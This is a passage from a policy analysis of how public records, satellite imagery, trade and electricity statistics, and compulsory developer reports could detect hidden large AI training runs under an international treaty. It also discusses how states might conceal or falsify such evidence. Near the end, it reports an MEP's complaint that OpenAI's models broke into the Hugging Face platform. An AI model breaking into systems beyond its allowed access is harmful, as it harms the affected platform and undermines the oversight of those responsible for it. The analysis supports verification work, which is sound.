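Public researchers could also overlook many data centers that they would recognize in an image if they had the address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it may miss obscure sites under 100 MW that no news report or database mentions. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs.

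Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. Under the assumptions used for the reference projects, 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27.

The paper acknowledges that its 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open analysis and that it has not studied active concealment in depth. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the paper leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and the difficulty of getting the United States and China to check each other's enforcement, any of which could make monitoring fail even where it is technically possible.

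### Official secrecy

A government can merge trade codes, classify permits or exempt military data centers from reporting. None of this changes the figures its trading partners publish or what satellites can detect, and a sudden loss of information may itself attract attention. Teague and colleagues similarly argue that exclusion zones and refusals to allow monitoring at underwater sites would raise suspicion.

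Secrecy is also often incomplete, because officials need to deal with suppliers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes researchers' analysis of thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The researchers found evidence that the military was acquiring advanced American chips, but the documents cover only what it chose to buy openly, so they may leave out its most sensitive projects.

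### Falsified statistics

A false figure can be harder to notice than a missing one because it can look normal. Economists have tested for false growth figures by checking them against things that should grow along with the economy. In 2001, Thomas Rawski pointed out that China had reported economic growth of 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while its recorded energy use fell by 12.8%. But the energy figures were unreliable too. China later revised its coal figures upward, partly because small mines that had officially closed were still producing.

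Satellite measurements of light at night avoid this problem because the government being tested does not collect them. Luis Martínez (2022) compared night-time light with reported growth in 184 countries and found that authoritarian governments reported more growth for the same increase in light. He estimated that they exaggerated annual growth by about 35%, so they would typically report a true rate of 3% as about 4%.

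Researchers disagree about the accuracy of China's official growth figures. Chen and colleagues (2019) used tax records and other indicators to estimate that the figures had overstated growth by 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) used night-time light and concluded that the figures might have understated growth.

These methods would not work well for finding a single data center. An error of 1.7% in a $20 trillion economy is $340 billion, about 75 times the cost of the large project's hardware. Martínez's result is an average over many countries and years, so it cannot show whether one government falsified one figure. Night-time light is a poor measure of computing because a data center can use as much electricity as a city while emitting little more light than a warehouse.

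To hide a data center, a government might need to change only one utility's reported sales or one month's server imports, whereas exaggerating growth means inflating a large total, and the government may do so year after year. A trading partner's export figures could expose a false import figure, but there might be no outside record of the utility's sales.

### A smaller project for the same capability

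Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

Chips improve as well. Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and early 2025, the chips in leading AI supercomputers became 1.6 times as fast each year and the systems became 1.34 times as energy-efficient. The table shows what the large project would need to reach the same capability in the same 290 days. It combines these rates with Ho and colleagues' central estimate and the 49% annual improvement in computing power per dollar given earlier.

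| Start of project | Total calculation | Leading chips | Site's power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | 145 MW | $4.5 billion |
| One year later | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 22,000 | 38 MW | $1.1 billion |
| Two years later | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,900 | 10 MW | $250 million |
| Three years later | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,100 | 2.7 MW | $60 million |

After two years, the project would have shrunk to about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder. After three, it would be below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

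These projections are uncertain, partly because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023. If compute needs halved only every 14 months, the slow end of their range, the site would take three years to shrink to 10 MW. They also measure progress by how well a model predicts text, which may not improve at the same rate as the abilities a treaty is meant to limit. A project that could not obtain newer chips would benefit only from better methods, and would still need about 4,400 H100s and 6.4 MW after three years.

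One reply is that the largest training runs keep growing. Pilz and colleagues found that their power needs double every year. A project that started at 145 MW and kept pace would need almost 1.2 GW after three years. If it instead stayed at 10^27 FLOP while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, it would fall behind by a factor of 125 over the same period.

This reply is persuasive if the main concern is a hidden project overtaking everyone else, but less so if a model of a certain ability is dangerous whatever its rivals can do. A successful treaty could also stop the largest declared runs from growing, so a hidden project would no longer need to grow to keep up. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that the compute limit would have to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

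Astral Codex Ten says that verification between distrustful countries would become impossible once a dangerous AI could be trained on a university laboratory's hardware. However, the AI Futures Project calculates that, under strict limits on algorithmic progress, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reply defending the plan justifies these limits on the grounds that better algorithms can spread to a hidden project, while additional compute at monitored sites cannot.

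## What the records show when combined

A monitor would read all these records together, so their value depends on when the first clear sign of a project appears and how much of the training run is left at that point. The timelines below follow the large reference project in three settings. In each one, the 290-day run starts on January 1, passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on January 3 and the American threshold of 10^26 on January 29, and ends on October 17.

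### A listed American company

Suppose a listed cloud company builds a new site in 2.3 years, the average for the four largest buyers. It applies for an air-quality permit three months before breaking ground, and the hardware arrives in equal monthly shipments from July to December.

| Record | First published | Time before training ends | Would the project stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | About 4 years before the run, if at all | 57 months | Perhaps, but the company may never build |
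| Air-quality permit | About 2.5 years before the run | 39 months | Yes, as a large data center |
| Satellite image of cleared land | Within weeks of groundbreaking | 36 months | Yes, if someone is watching the site |
| National construction spending | A month after each month of work | 35 months | No, under 1% of the total |
| Server imports | Early September | 13 months | No, about 2.5% of a month's imports |
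| Company accounts | Late October | 12 months | No, 3–6% of a quarter's capex at the four largest buyers |
| Hourly grid demand | January 1 | 9.5 months | Only in a small grid area |
| The utility's annual sales | The following autumn | About 11 months too late | Yes, at a small utility |

The permit gives more than three years' warning that a company is building a data center big enough for the run, but none of the records shows the run itself.

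The site would not look unusual either. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts almost 1,500 large data centers in the world's construction pipeline, almost half of them in the United States. The U.S. sites would add about 45 GW of computing equipment, or roughly 60 MW each. A monitor would have early notice of hundreds of sites but no reason to single out the reference project, which at 130 MW is about twice the U.S. average and 0.3% of the U.S. total.

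A company that already has a large site would give no warning. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. It could finish the run in about 20 days.

### A state program

If a government builds the same site with money from a secret budget and withholds the permits and electricity figures, a foreign monitor still has satellite images and other countries' export statistics. How much the monitor can learn from the export statistics depends on where the chips come from.

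If the servers come from Taiwan over the twelve months before the run, they add $300 million a month to Taiwan's exports. If they go to a country that normally buys few servers, the jump would appear in the February figures at the latest. An analyst would probably want to see it last three months before raising an alarm, which leaves about 18 months before training ends. In China, the same deliveries would add about 3% to monthly imports and would look like ordinary demand. Chips made in China would not appear in trade figures.

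Satellites could fill part of the gap, because a 145 MW site is far larger than the sites a published classifier missed. If builders install the cooling equipment six months before the run and an analyst searches the whole country every three months, the analyst would find the site between 12 and 16 months before training ends. If the builders disguise the site as a factory or put it underground, the public records might give no warning.

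The public evidence is therefore weakest for a country that already imports many servers or makes its own chips. China does both and is the country an American verifier would most want to check.

### A fast build

xAI's first 100,000 chips at Colossus took 122 days to install in an empty factory. A company that matched this pace would begin work on September 1 to start training on January 1. The table assumes that it brings in gas turbines on the first day, as temporary equipment.

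| Date | What becomes public | Would the project stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| About November 1 | Construction spending for September | No |
| Early November | Server imports for September | No, under 4% of the month's total |
| November or December | Cooling equipment, in satellite images | Yes, if someone is watching the factory |
| January 1 | Hourly grid demand | In a small grid area, if the site uses the grid |
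| About January 8 | A week of daily gas deliveries | Yes, if an interstate pipeline supplies the site |
| August 31 | A turbine permit, if officials allow 364 days without one, as in Memphis | Yes, but the run is more than four-fifths complete |

Official statistics would reveal the training run about nine months before it ends, but not before it starts. By the time the gas deliveries stood out, the run would already have passed the EU's threshold. Satellite images could add a month or two of warning, but only for a monitor who already suspected the factory.

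### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. The following example is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the error rates of these records.

Suppose that the world has 1,325 large data centers and that one of them is illicit. The number is the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for sites above 10 MW. They note that this 2023 estimate is probably too low because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. The largest cloud and internet companies alone had 1,297 large data centers, according to a newer count in Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*.

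Suppose also that a test based on one record flags 95% of illicit sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The probability that a flagged site is illicit is

P = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the share of illicit sites that the test catches, f is the share of innocent sites that it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all sites that are illicit. The test wrongly flags 5% of 1,324 sites, or about 66. It has a 95% chance of also flagging the illicit one, so a flagged site is illicit about 1.4% of the time.

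A second record whose errors are unrelated to those of the first would clear all but three of the 66 innocent sites.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of catching the illicit site | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 95% | 66 | 1.4% |
| Two independent records agree | 90% | 3.3 | 21% |
| Three independent records agree | 86% | 0.2 | 84% |
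| Either of two independent records | 99.8% | 129 | 0.8% |
| Two records agree, but half the time one copies the other | 93% | 35 | 2.6% |

Requiring the records to agree makes an alarm more credible, but it also gives an illicit site more chances to go undetected. A monitor who can inspect sites easily should accept more false alarms than one who has to accuse a government in public. At the OPCW's rate of 200 industrial inspections a year, an AI inspectorate could visit all 67 flagged sites in about four months. Without a right to inspect, the list would be almost useless as evidence against any one site.

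The last row shows why the source of each record matters. A news report and a database entry may both repeat the same company announcement. A government that wants to hide a site can alter both the site's permits and the utility's sales records, so they would agree but both be wrong. A trading partner's export figures and a commercial satellite image are a better pair because the government controls neither.

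Records collected separately can all lead an analyst to the same wrong conclusion about what a site is for. A legal data center needs generators, imports servers and uses a lot of electricity, so it would show up in permits, customs figures and power data. When these records agree, they are good evidence that the building is a data center but almost no evidence of whether someone inside is breaking a training limit. Combining public records therefore works best for finding undeclared sites, where the existence of the data center is itself the violation.

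### What role verification proposals give public data

Wasil and colleagues compare several imperfect methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, hoping that they will cover each other's gaps. Other researchers rely much less on the kinds of records discussed here.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers. They give the example of a training run split among twenty sites of 5,000 H100s. Each site would use about 6 MW, as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They suggest a state would accept a 30% higher cost to split a run this way. They also point out that a search for data centers would lead inspectors to many buildings with no AI chips, some of them running classified government networks. In 2024 more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since.

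Their argument is strong for new chips, because fewer than twenty factories can make them. It is weaker for the millions of chips already sold, because someone first has to find them. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but think focusing on data centers may be enough for a domestic regulator. Public data would mainly supply production totals, which a verifier could compare with the number of tracked chips. Companies would have to supply the serial numbers and customer lists.

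*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives public data a smaller role, using satellite images and open sources only to supplement six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It warns that states could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers solve several technical problems, so for now the plan depends on the people-based layers. Public data is already available, which is a good reason to use it in the meantime.

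Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites, intelligence and other methods that need no cooperation can reveal the "broad shape" of a country's investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably reveal what the computers are calculating. The paper proposes verifying the calculations with special hardware in data centers and a jointly verified facility that can check the results without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

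*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for cross-checking. Under its draft treaty, everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to declare them. Governments would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip and server makers, then use satellites and power data to look for omissions. Inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

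Public data would matter most in a system modeled on anti-money-laundering rules. A monitoring center would link company registers, customs records, permits, grid requests and job advertisements, so an analyst could see that a company founded last month had bought servers and leased a warehouse beside a substation. Wasil and colleagues describe how one bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

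That success depended on a bank that knew its customer and had a legal duty to report. But American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up closely. A similar system for AI would probably need to place the same duty on chip sellers and cloud companies, and analysts could use public data to decide which reports to read first.

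### Compulsory reports from developers

A compulsory report can give a regulator the number of FLOP in a training run, which no economic record contains. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the EU's compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing the training into stages.

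The large project's notice would be due by January 17 at the latest, 273 days before training ends. It should come earlier, because the developer would know the planned size in advance. According to recital 112 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers allocate computing resources up front, so they can tell before training finishes whether a model will pass the threshold.

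The EU's AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the office can now demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a model off the market. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the act, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Even with strong legal powers, a regulator that depends on developers for information can learn about incidents late. The act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, which would include the state program described above.

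The United States nearly adopted a reporting system that would have given earlier notice. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports from any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Companies would also have had to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The large project's peak speed is at that limit in 16-bit arithmetic and twice the limit in 8-bit.

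A run planned for January 1 would have appeared in the report due the previous July 15, about 15 months before training ended. In the fast build, that due date falls a month and a half before work on the factory begins. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that at most 15 companies would have to report, spending a total of 5,000 hours a year. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters, which would have made it harder to stop reporting unnoticed.

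BIS sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, but it had not finalized the quarterly rule when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the executive order behind it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the order as "now-repealed".

State laws don't replace the lost notice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. Neither requires developers to announce a training run before it starts. Congress has not passed a general reporting requirement either, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

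Public records and compulsory reports fail in different ways, so a regulator gains from having both. A dishonest developer can leave a training run out of its report, but it can't easily hide a 145 MW building from satellites. A regulator could list every site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, ask each owner who rents the chips, and check whether those customers have filed reports. A foreign verifier benefits much less, because American law would have kept the BIS reports confidential, and a government hiding its own project could excuse that project from reporting.

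### Better statistics and what they would reveal about companies

Giving AI servers their own HS code would remove ordinary computers from the import figures. About half of world trade under the three codes in early 2025 was AI hardware, so a dedicated code would roughly double the large project's share of the total. If its servers arrived over a year, they would go from about 1% to 2.5% of the American import figure, which is still too little to notice. In the EU they would go from 7% to 13%, which might be enough to notice.

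Customs offices could learn more by recording the number of chips and their total computing speed. If quantities were recorded in H100-equivalents, analysts would not have to guess the price, which is the largest source of error in the estimate of Alphabet's purchases. Importers would have to look up the specifications of what they buy, and a few would get them wrong. Exporters and importers already disagree about which code a server belongs under, so a new code would probably make mirror statistics worse for the first year or two.

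The next edition of the HS takes effect in January 2028, and its contents are already settled, so a new six-digit code probably couldn't take effect until the 2030s. Countries can add their own digits much sooner. If Taiwan, the United States, Mexico and Malaysia all adopted the same definition, they would cover many of the most important routes.

Export permits could provide similar information. The United States drafted a rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports to any country, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The permits would have given American officials a record of each buyer and destination, though outsiders probably couldn't have seen it.

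Publishing trade figures faster would do little to help a monitor detect a 290-day run. Cutting the US delay from five weeks to two would save only three weeks, and the project does not stand out in those figures. Publishing electricity figures faster would help more. A utility's annual sales now appear almost a year after the run ends. If the EIA published each utility's sales to data centers monthly, with the same eight-week delay as its state figures, January's sales would be public by the end of March, about 200 days before training ends.

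In both cases, the more precisely a figure isolates AI hardware or data centers, the more likely it is to describe one company, and statistical offices would then suppress it under their existing confidentiality rules. The EIA could instead publish a range, such as 100–200 MW. That would hide month-to-month changes from competitors but still show that a site the size of the large project had started up.

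Governments could also let AI regulators see the unpublished answers to statistical surveys. This would be cheap and fast, but companies answer partly because the law forbids using their answers against them. Most private owners already leave the Census Bureau's construction survey unanswered, and more might if a regulator could read the forms. A separate compulsory report, like the one BIS proposed, would give the regulator the same facts without discouraging companies from answering the surveys.

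If treaty members exchanged unpublished customs records for AI servers, as the United States and Canada do for their trade with each other, competitors would learn nothing. But each government would find out who the others' largest buyers were and where they got their hardware.
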